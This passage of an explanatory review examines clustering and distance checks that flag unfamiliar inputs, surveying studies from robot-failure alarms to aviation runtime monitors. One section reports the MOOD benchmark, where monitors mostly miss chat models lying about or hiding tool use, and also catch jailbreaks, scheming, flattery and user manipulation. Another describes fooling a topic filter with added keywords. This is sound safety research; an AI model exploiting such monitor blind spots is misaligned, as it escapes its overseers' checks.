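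When only a quarter of the intents are known, the check itself could be responsible. Valid requests then make up only a quarter of the test, so an out-of-scope F1 of 95% is possible even if the check rejects almost a third of them. This is a real concern because the radius is tight. For CLINC150, λ is 0.5, so if distances are normally distributed, 31% of a cluster's own members lie beyond its radius. Some of them will fall inside another cluster, but the F1 scores don't show how many.

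Removing the check and letting the next stage reject requests lowered the out-of-scope F1 by 2 to 22 points. A larger model evidently doesn't guarantee a better embedding for measuring distance. Detection got worse when a general language model six times the size replaced the small sentence encoder, so that the same model did every stage. With a quarter of the StackOverflow intents known, the F1 fell from 94.5% to 45.0%.

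Xu and colleagues attribute part of their success to having several clusters for each intent, but they didn't compare two centroids with one. They also chose λ using out-of-scope examples, which other developers may not have.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for warning that such a robot is about to fail, including k-means as a baseline.

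The baseline takes the model's internal embedding at each moment, keeps its main directions with PCA, and compares it with two sets of centroids. One set comes from successful attempts and the other from failed ones:

score = (distance to nearest success centroid) − (distance to nearest failure centroid)

The score is an embedding's distance from the successes minus its distance from the failures, so a high score suggests failure. A coverage check, by contrast, uses only the distance from the successes. Because of the subtraction, an embedding 100 units from the successes and 101 from the failures scores −1, which looks safe even though the embedding resembles neither.

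The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. In each cell, the first figure is for tasks in the detector's training data and the second is for new tasks. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are robot models, and the first three rows are results from simulations.

| Robot model and tasks | K-means | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Hide-and-Seek |
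|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53% / 49% | 67% / 51% | 76% / 64% | 85% / 83% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 59% / 46% | 79% / 63% | 58% / 62% | 89% / 89% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 64% / 62% | 64% / 61% | 54% / 70% | 86% / 71% |
| π0.5, real cubes | 53% / 47% | 68% / 68% | 67% / 66% | 97% / 91% |
| π0.5, real kitchen objects | 54% / 57% | 78% / 63% | 69% / 64% | 97% / 97% |

K-means performed close to chance in most of these tests. Its best results were on VLABench, where it did about as well as Mahalanobis distance. The tests were small, with 36 to 40 attempts in each evaluation on a real robot, so differences of a few points mean little. But k-means scored far below Hide-and-Seek, the researchers' own method, in every test.

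Hide-and-Seek is a small recurrent network, so it can take the recent past into account, whereas k-means judges each moment separately. It is trained to score the most suspicious moment of each failed attempt higher than the most suspicious moment of each successful one. This helps because a failed attempt may consist mostly of normal movements, as when a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl.

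Predicting failure is also a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues didn't disturb their real robots or introduce strange objects, so the failures arose in ordinary scenes. On new tasks, by contrast, even a successful attempt may look unfamiliar. These results are a good reason not to use k-means alone as a failure alarm, but they don't measure how well it would detect a camera fault or an unfamiliar room. The baseline's weakness can't all be attributed to clustering, because it also differs from the nearest-neighbour method in using PCA and Euclidean distance.

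### Stopping software agents on unfamiliar screens

Some AI agents operate phones, computers and web browsers by looking at screenshots and choosing where to tap or type. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, check each pair of screenshot and instruction before the agent acts. They use a single centroid, but they model the distances from it in more detail than a simple threshold does:

1. Take the embeddings of the training pairs from one of the agent's encoder layers, and calculate their centroid.
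2. Measure the distance of every training pair from this centroid.
3. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the distances, using the Bayesian information criterion to choose how many.
4. Accept a new input at distance d if, for at least one of these distributions, with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ,

|d − μⱼ| ≤ nσⱼ

where n is a setting. The accepted region is therefore one or more hollow shells around the centroid. An input can be too close to the centroid as well as too far away, which makes sense in high dimensions, where hardly any normal inputs lie near the centre.

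In the ten-point example, the distances from the overall centroid at (6, 6) have a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1. With one distribution and n = 2, the check accepts distances from 3.2 to 11.4. It correctly flags an input at (6, 6), which a single ordinary cluster would rate as perfect. But because distance from one centroid contains no information about direction, it accepts (12, 0), which is as far from the centroid as the training point (0, 0) but more than eight units from the nearest training point.

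Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on AITZ, a dataset from more than 70 Android apps, and used eight other datasets as out-of-distribution inputs. GEM's accuracy was 100% on five of them, 99.4% on a sixth, and 89.5% and 96.9% on the two desktop datasets. On average, its accuracy was 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of five other methods on each dataset.

The desktop figures make GEM look better at detecting OOD inputs than it was. If precision and recall treat in-distribution inputs as positive, as the paper's FPR95 does, only about 7% of the inputs in the test with 96.9% accuracy were OOD. On that assumption, GEM accepted every in-distribution input but also about 46% of the OOD inputs. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about 44% for the other desktop dataset.

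The perfect scores may also be easier to achieve than they look. Every normal input came from AITZ and every OOD input came from another dataset, so GEM could tell them apart by screen size or the wording of instructions. An agent also needs a warning when a familiar app lacks the function the user asks for, and these tests don't isolate such cases.

GEM's accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. With five encoders from the Qwen2-VL family and a related agent, its accuracy on phone datasets was 94% to 99.8%. With two encoders from OS-Atlas, another agent model, it was 33%, and the accompanying F1 score implies that GEM accepted nearly all the OOD inputs. Wu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to OS-Atlas having been trained on most of these phone datasets. With two general image-and-text encoders, accuracy was 29% and 30%.

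The check took little extra time, adding 0.05 seconds to a 0.77-second step and about 11 minutes to 3.6 hours of training. In another test, the agent handed flagged steps to GPT-4o, a larger model in the cloud. This raised the share of correct steps from 49.4% to 58.8% on a mixture of AITZ and one other dataset. The test didn't compare this with handing over the same number of steps at random, so some of the gain may come from using GPT-4o more often.

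### Keeping a chat assistant on topic

A public chatbot for one subject can become expensive if people use it for other subjects. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested a filter for an assistant that answers questions about Japanese export controls. The filter averages the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions into one centroid and refuses any question whose cosine similarity to that centroid is below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that most accurately separated those 86 questions from 86 off-topic ones.

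The researchers then tried to fool the filter by adding one to five export-control terms to the start of off-topic questions. With an encoder based on Google's Gemma 2 language model, the centroid filter refused 98.5% of 336 such questions with one added term and 100% with five. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between on-topic and off-topic examples, refused 98.2% with one term but only 51.5% with five. The researchers suggest that random technical terms move a question away from the tight group of real export-control questions.

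Their conclusion that the centroid filter resists this trick better holds mainly for that encoder. With each of the four other encoders, the support vector machine rejected more of the 336 questions, however many terms were added. With five added terms, it rejected between 57% and 70% of the questions, compared with between 9% and 58% for the centroid filter. The Gemma encoder also took about ten times as long as one of the smaller encoders.

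Rzepka and colleagues measured refusals only on off-topic questions, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%. Their test with 34 off-topic questions translated into English has the same problem. The centroid filter refused all 34 with three of the encoders, including one designed only for Japanese. That encoder may place English text far from Japanese text, and the filter would then also refuse English questions about export controls. Testing the filter on held-out on-topic questions in both languages would show how many legitimate users it turns away.

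### Learning what safe prompts look like

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to harmful prompts. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe examples, about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions, and treats unusual prompts as potentially harmful. It embeds each prompt with three encoders and calculates four nearest-neighbour statistics for each embedding, instead of using centroids.

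One of these statistics is close to a coverage check. It draws a ball around each safe training example, with a radius equal to the distance to that example's k-th nearest neighbour, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball. Two of the other statistics use neighbours among the inputs being tested, so a prompt's score can depend on which other prompts the system checks with it. A second model, trained on the statistics of safe prompts, turns all 12 numbers into one score.

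The table gives the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones. The T3 figures are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine as its second model.

| Harmful prompts | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| PolyGuard (violations of coding policies) | 1.0% | 36.2% |
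| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (questions with safe lookalikes) | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 did extremely well on some datasets and badly on others. It detects prompts that are unusual compared with its training data, which is only a clue that they are harmful. The safe prompts in each test came from the same kinds of source as the training data, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. T3 could therefore get good results on offensive tweets partly by detecting that they are tweets, and it might flag harmless tweets too. It did badly on BeaverTails and XSTest, where many of the harmful inputs are worded like ordinary questions.

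Ganguly and colleagues also compared two distances from a single mean, using 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 73.3%, and Mahalanobis distance had 94.4%. The safe embeddings lay mostly in a thin shell around the mean, so Euclidean distance did little to separate the two groups. This is a strong reason to try whitening text embeddings before k-means, although the experiment didn't include k-means.

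### Adding a distance check to a safety classifier

Distance checks can also work alongside a classifier that looks for known kinds of harm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built the MOOD benchmark to measure how much the combination helps with new kinds of misbehaviour by chat models. Because existing safety classifiers may already have seen most known failures, they trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set.

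Their distance check fits one Gaussian to the classifier's internal activations on safe conversations and measures the Mahalanobis distance from its mean. It therefore has a single centroid and no clusters. A second detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. To combine them, the researchers add a multiple of the OOD score to the classifier's score:

combined score = classifier score + λ × OOD score

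They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce detection of familiar kinds of harm. This avoids tuning on the withheld failures.

The table shows the share of each failure that the monitors caught when they flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The classifier is based on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The first row covers familiar kinds of harm, and the next seven cover the withheld failures.

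| Type of failure | Classifier | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
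| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of all eight** | **38.8%** | **44.8%** | **45.7%** |

For the seven withheld failures alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with the distance check and to 39.2% with both detectors, so most of the gain comes from the distance check. The improvement is large for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But the combined monitor still misses nearly all the insecure code and the deception about tools. An OOD detector would be most useful for these failures, because the classifier alone misses them too.

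The size of the gain depends on the model. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, both detectors together raised the average across all eight categories from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% that a classifier 20 times larger achieved alone. For Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, they raised it only from 40.4% to 40.8%.

The choice of embedding mattered as much as adding the detector. The 44.8% in the table comes from the activations at the last token of a conversation. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, barely better than no distance check. Feng and colleagues point out that the classifier makes its decision from the last token, so its training concentrates the useful information there.

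They also measured false alarms on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which was not in the training set. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector it flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the rate fell to 7.6%, while the average across all eight categories stayed at 44.8%.

A simple calculation suggests why so few examples were enough. Suppose Swahili shifts a conversation by s along a direction in which the other N training conversations don't vary. Adding 20 shifted conversations gives that direction a variance of about 20s²/N, so the shift adds only

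s² / (20s²/N) = N/20

to the squared Mahalanobis distance, however large s is. With 40,000 training conversations, that is 2,000, while typical squared distances in this experiment were 2,500 to 10,000. In a k-means check, developers could instead give the 20 conversations a cluster of their own, but its radius would depend on only 20 points.

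## Does a covered input mean a reliable answer?

Coverage and correctness can combine in four ways. The table shows them for a vehicle classifier, with invented counts for 10,000 inputs.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | 9,200, such as an ordinary lorry | 300, such as a van that looks like many of the training lorries |
| **Not covered** | 350, such as a lorry in light fog | 150, such as a bicycle, for which the classifier has no label |

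The classifier gets 30% of the flagged inputs wrong and only about 3% of the accepted ones, so a flag is a useful warning. But the check accepts 300 of the 450 inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### Wrong answers to covered inputs

Some errors happen because classes overlap. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for this overlap in chemical data. Laboratories measure the property that decides a compound's class with limited precision, and the descriptors may leave out a subtle difference between the classes. Suppose 70% of the compounds in a small region are safe and 30% are toxic, and the descriptors can't tell them apart. The best answer for that region is "safe", which is wrong 30% of the time. More training data would cover the region better but would not reduce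 these errors.

Wrong training labels can also make the classifier give a wrong answer on a covered input. K-means ignores labels, so mislabelled examples cover a region just as well as correctly labelled ones. If annotators labelled every picture of a certain van as a lorry, the classifier will learn the mistake and the check will accept new pictures of that van.

A new class can also fall inside a covered region. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

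The check is also no sufficient defence against inputs that an attacker has built to look ordinary.

### Right answers to unfamiliar inputs

Klingspohn and colleagues explain why a model may still give the right answer for an input isolated from the training data. A two-class model has a decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to the other. If training examples are scarce near part of the boundary, the model may have put it in the wrong place, and isolated inputs there are risky. But an isolated input can also lie at the outer edge of a class, well away from the boundary. Suppose a model calls compounds toxic if a score exceeds 5, and the training scores run from 0 to 10. A compound with a score of 14 is unlike the training data, but the model will probably classify it correctly if the trend continues. Distance from the training data can't distinguish this compound from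 an isolated one near the boundary.

In a control system, a wrong model output may do no harm. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. With many of the new settings, the movements became very improbable given the training data, but the pole stayed up. The network coped with changes in mass on average but did worse with stronger gravity and some pole lengths.

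Lin and colleagues therefore propose predicting danger directly. For the cart, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Their monitor predicts the next movements and calculates how close the system will come to breaking either limit. This works better than flagging unfamiliar inputs if developers can state the safety rule using quantities the system measures. It doesn't help with a photograph classifier, whose mistakes don't show up as a position or an angle.

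### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should stop judging monitors by how well they detect OOD inputs. What matters for safety is whether a monitor rejects the model's wrong answers. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}

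A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. Two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes, so each has its own scope, while the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is the same for both. (Balditsyn and colleagues' score for activity recognition also judges flags by whether the prediction was correct.)

Guérin and colleagues also object that the line between in-distribution and OOD is often arbitrary. When they moderately brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, a network's accuracy fell by about 13% but remained above 80%. If developers call these images OOD, a perfect OOD detector will reject all of them, including the large majority that the network classifies correctly.

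To measure the difference, they counted the errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used three image datasets, with two networks for each. Each dataset had nine sets of OOD images, which made 54 tests in total: three sets with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three altered by attack algorithms. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect detector by rejecting those images.

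Rejecting an image from a new class is always correct, because the network has no right answer to give. But in the median test, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on in-distribution images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on how many OOD images a test contains, and could be much worse in real use. Suppose a network gets 5% of normal images wrong. If a test has 10,000 normal images and 10,000 from new classes, the network makes 500 errors on the normal images and 10,000 on the rest, so a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 images come from new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

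Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and a method that puts boxes around the training embeddings. The ranking changed when they tested how well the monitors caught the networks' errors instead of OOD inputs. The box method caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage didn't show up in the OOD tests. Developers who want to catch errors may therefore choose the wrong monitor if they rely on OOD benchmarks.

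The main reply to this argument is that counting errors requires the right answers. Developers have these for their test data, but not for conditions they never thought to collect data on. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors on a hospital's existing scans may catch none of those caused by a new scanner. A check for unfamiliar inputs at least gives a warning when the measured error rate may no longer apply. Guérin and colleagues sensibly recommend including OOD examples in tests that count errors, but this doesn't measure how a monitor will handle kinds of novelty missing from the test.

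### The classifier's own confidence

A classifier's own confidence is usually more useful than distance for finding errors on familiar kinds of input. Klingspohn and colleagues compared the two on ten chemical datasets with six types of classifier, including random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. They measured novelty by the distance or angle between a compound and its five nearest training compounds, and confidence by the classifier's output, such as its estimated probability for the predicted class.

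They used each measure to rank compounds from the most confident prediction of one class to the most confident prediction of the other, then calculated the ranking's AUROC. The ranking also depends on the predicted classes, so even a poor measure can score well above 50%. The table gives results for random forests on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Compounds | Class probability | Best novelty measure |
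|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 6,512 | 87% | 81% |
| CYP1A2 | 7,485 | 90% | 85% |
| hERG | 561 | 86% | 80% |
| FXa | 435 | 98% | 97% |

No novelty measure did better than a confidence measure for the same classifier on any dataset, although a few tied. With random forests, class probability ranked the predictions significantly better than chance on all ten datasets. The best novelty measure, which was based on angles, did so on only five. The gaps were largest on problems of medium difficulty. If a classifier is almost always right, or little better than guessing, a better measure of confidence can't change much.

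Confidence reflects an input's distance to the decision boundary, where classes overlap and most errors occur. A novelty measure doesn't use the class labels. This makes Stanforth's weak result for the cluster measure less surprising.

The comparison favours confidence, however, because the test compounds mostly came from random splits of the same datasets as the training compounds, so few of them can have been very unfamiliar. The experiment therefore shows how to find errors among ordinary compounds, but provides little evidence about a new family of chemicals. Klingspohn and colleagues agree that novelty detectors are still useful for showing when chemists have moved on to new kinds of compounds.

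Confidence does much worse with OOD inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks trained on ImageNet, using several scores based on the networks' outputs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, these scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. Developers who need to catch both ordinary errors and OOD inputs should use confidence and distance together, with a separate test for each problem.

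Adding a distance score to a confidence score doesn't always help. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on OOD images of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets.

### What distance cannot answer

Li and colleagues argue more broadly against using a classifier's embeddings to detect OOD inputs, because being far from the training data isn't the same as coming from a different distribution, and a better distance formula won't change that.

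One estimate of the unavoidable error comes from a simple linear classifier trained to separate the embeddings of normal and OOD images. This "oracle" had examples of both, while a real detector wouldn't have the OOD examples. It still couldn't fully separate ImageNet photographs from a difficult set of pictures showing other classes. Even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect.

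Detection also suffered from directions in the embedding that didn't help separate the images. For each OOD dataset, the researchers tried several numbers of main directions and kept the best, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But with one network, the directions that worked best for the difficult set made detection worse on textures and on pictures of plants and animals, so the best distance depends on the OOD data.

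Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses. The dogs among the cats are still good evidence of the problem, since no distance rule can separate inputs with the same embedding.

The argument is strongest against the claim that a distance check detects new classes. It is a weaker objection to developers using a coverage check only to find out whether the training set contained anything similar in the chosen embedding. A "yes" then means only that the check found no reason for concern.

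Li and colleagues also point out that rejecting unfamiliar inputs may be the wrong goal. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a model that can read the new images to one that flags them all. Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at reading them. When the researchers trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

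### Testing monitors on aircraft landings

Work on landing aircraft by camera has continued the debate in 2026. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a group that includes Guérin, treat unfamiliar inputs and model errors as separate threats that need separate monitors. They trained a network to find the runway in synthetic images and added three monitors:

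- **Operating conditions.** The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain (ODD).
- **Input.** The second measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
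- **Model.** The third groups the network's internal values for correct training detections, draws a box around each group and rejects detections that fall outside the boxes.

Under this scheme, a clustering check is a model monitor if it uses the task network's own embeddings and an input monitor if it uses raw measurements. Dario and colleagues distinguish the two because an unusual embedding may come from a strange image or from the network responding strangely to an ordinary one.

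They tested the monitors on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of rejected images on which the network was wrong.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
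| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch almost half of the errors. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors. On these images, the first two monitors did hardly better than random rejection, and only the model monitor clearly picked out errors. There may still be good reason to reject an image from outside the operating conditions, since the developers never promised that the system would work there.

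The result was different when the researchers corrupted the images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The input monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor rejected only 13% and caught few of the errors. One likely reason is that the model monitor examines the runways that the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds none. This supports the reply to Guérin's argument, since the monitor that best detected ordinary errors missed most errors on heavily corrupted images.

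In medium fog, the input monitor caught 76% of the network's errors but also rejected 79% of the images the network got right. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of all images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images, presumably because this kind of blur had less effect on the four image properties the monitor measures.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) looks inside a network that locates the corners of a runway, for evidence that it has found the information its task requires. The network divides an image into patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers, called its embedding. The researchers found 512 directions, which they call atoms, and can approximate a patch's embedding well by adding up at most eight of them.

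They then sorted the atoms by how consistently they appeared in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. Atoms that were about equally common in all four usually corresponded to content, such as runway edges and markings. The others tended to reflect the style of one source, such as its colours or textures. About 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation fell on content atoms.

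The run-time monitor records which atoms are present in an image and calculates

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if not, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The constant b can't be positive and the weights β can't be negative, so the monitor tends to reject an input unless enough supporting atoms are present. Unlike a coverage check, which accepts an input for being close to past examples, this monitor requires particular features. It had an AUROC of 96% with only 34 atoms.

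That test was much easier than predicting errors. The negative examples were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, so the monitor learned to detect whether a runway was in view. Its training data also included such crops. Relying on content doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A network trained from scratch put 80% of its weight on content atoms, almost the same share as the main network, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the main network.

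### Putting a flag into a safety argument

Safety engineers often need an upper limit on how often a system will fail. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate one in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. The method extends their earlier work on assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The calculation can include evidence from run-time measures such as uncertainty wrappers, software that surrounds a model and estimates the uncertainty of each answer.

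Let q be the probability that an input is outside the model's intended scope, and f the probability of failure for an input inside it. (Scope here means the conditions that the developers intend the model to handle, not the set of inputs it gets right.) Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails there. The total probability of failure is then

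P(failure) ≤ q + (1 − q) × f

If q is 0.02 and f is 0.01, the limit is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298. About two-thirds of this comes from inputs outside the scope, so a model that never failed inside its scope would still have a limit of 0.02.

Developers have to estimate f by testing the model on correctly labelled inputs that represent its intended use and were not used to develop it. They should use an upper confidence limit, not just the observed failure rate. For example, 10 failures in 1,000 tests give an observed rate of 1%, but an upper limit of about 1.7% at 95% confidence. To support an upper limit of 1% at the same confidence, they need at least 299 tests with no failures.

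Wrong labels in the test data can hide failures. Kläs and colleagues allow for this by adding the share of wrong labels to f, which assumes that each one hid a failure. If 1% of the labels are wrong, f rises to 0.02 and the total limit to 0.0396.

The value of q is harder to justify because statistics alone usually can't provide it. Developers can combine records of past use with deliberately pessimistic estimates from experts. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a car has a system that recognises German stop signs. The car may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs, so q should grow over time. The share of inputs that a coverage check flags is not an estimate of q, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses.

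If a check detects a share d of the inputs outside the scope, and the system then handles them safely, the limit becomes

P(failure) ≤ q(1 − d) + (1 − q) × f

With d = 0.8, the limit would be 0.0138, less than half the original. But Kläs and colleagues know of no sound way to justify a value of d for a detector that learns only from normal data, because developers have no representative sample of the inputs it should catch. They recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. For a clustering check, d is then zero and the limit stays at 0.0298.

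A simpler check may have a measurable effect. Suppose half of the cases outside the scope occur because the car has left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of these. Then d is 0.495, and the limit falls to 0.0199. Developers can also subtract the failures that a monitor catches inside the scope, because they can count these on labelled test data.

### Responding to a flag

A flag prevents harm only if the system can do something safer than use the model's answer. The main options are:

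- **Abstain.** The system gives no answer. This suits a photo album, but an aircraft can't stop making decisions halfway through a landing.
- **Use a fallback.** Kläs and colleagues mention switching to a less effective algorithm with proven safety, slowing down, or carrying out a manoeuvre that minimises risk. Another neural network trained on the same data would be a poor fallback, because the same input may be unfamiliar to both.
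- **Ask a person.** The person needs enough time and information to make a better decision. A doctor can examine a flagged scan later that day, but a driver may have only seconds to take over.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air taxi that uses a camera to look for people on the landing pad. If it finds any, the taxi aborts the landing and can go to another pad. Monitors check whether the camera system is working under suitable conditions, and a similar safe alternative has to be available if they raise an alarm.

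Doing nothing can be dangerous even in a system that only talks to people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) discusses this for speech interfaces in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. If the interface works badly, for instance because of cockpit noise, muting it isn't enough. The system should offer another way to communicate, confirm that it is working, and let the user switch back when conditions improve.

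### What European aviation guidance asks for

According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance lists three things to monitor while a system is running: the model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. A clustering check can help monitor the inputs, or the internal representation if the check uses the model's embeddings, but it doesn't test whether the output makes sense.

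Torens and colleagues add that the guidance requires developers to supervise both the operational design domain and OOD data, which can differ. In their flight tests, the domain limited altitude to between 20 and 50 metres. A picture from 55 metres could look much like the training images and pass a coverage check, so the system needs a separate altitude limit. A picture from 30 metres could show a surface absent from the training images, so the system also needs to check the image itself.

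Under EASA's definition, the permitted range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another. Clusters can represent this dependence, which separate limits on each parameter can't. A k-means check on altitude and speed could accept fast flight at high altitude and slow flight at low altitude, but flag fast flight near the ground.

The guidance is a step toward binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal was open for comment for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

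### When to refit the clusters

If developers replace or retrain the embedding network, they need to compute new clusters and set a new threshold. If they replace only the model that gives the answers, and a separate network produces the embeddings, the old clusters still describe the same training data. But the new model will make different mistakes, so they should measure again how many errors the check catches.

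Developers also need to refit the clusters after training the model on new data, because otherwise the check will keep flagging inputs that the model has learned to handle. If they add flagged inputs to the clusters without first training or testing the model on them, the flags will stop but the model's answers won't improve.

If the number of flags rises, developers should investigate before refitting the clusters. They should have people label a sample of the flagged inputs, then compare the model's answers with the labels. If the model does well, the inputs are new but harmless, and developers can add them to the clusters. If it does badly, the flags were correct and the model needs more training. Refitting doesn't help if the right answers have changed while the inputs look the same.

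Guérin and colleagues suggest fitting a monitor only on training examples that the model gets right. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers. Removing such images tightened the boxes of a simple box monitor. Across the 54 tests, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%. The gain may be smaller for clusters with percentile radii, which already exclude the most distant points.

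### How automatic updates move the boundary

It may seem safe to let the system update its clusters with every input it accepts, since the check has judged these inputs to be familiar. But each update changes what the check will accept next. Suppose a cluster has N training points and a fixed radius r, and every new input arrives at its edge, always on the same side. The first one moves the centroid by r/(N + 1), the next by r/(N + 2), and so on. After m inputs, the centroid has moved by about

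r × ln(1 + m/N)

With 100 training points, the centroid moves one radius after about 172 inputs and two radii after about 639. The cluster then no longer contains its original centre, even though the check accepted every input. The centroid moves much faster if the system also discards its oldest points. Real inputs will rarely all fall on one side of the centroid, but a slowly failing sensor can shift them steadily in one direction.

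Automatic updates can also shrink the covered region. Suppose the inputs don't change and the centroid stays where it is, but the system keeps resetting the radius to the 95th percentile of the distances of recently accepted inputs. Those inputs already exclude the furthest 5%, so each update cuts off another 5% of what remains. After ten updates, the check accepts only about 57% of normal inputs.

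People need to review inputs before the system uses them to update the clusters, as with threshold updates. They should review a random sample of accepted inputs as well as flagged ones, or nobody will notice errors inside the covered region. Developers can also keep the original clusters and compare them with the updated ones on a fixed set of known OOD inputs. If the updated check accepts more of these inputs than the original did, the boundary has probably moved too far.

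Automatic updating is safer if the system soon finds out whether it was right. Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts a range for how close a car will come to an obstacle, and can later compare this with what happened. It adjusts the error rate δₜ that it uses to set the range:

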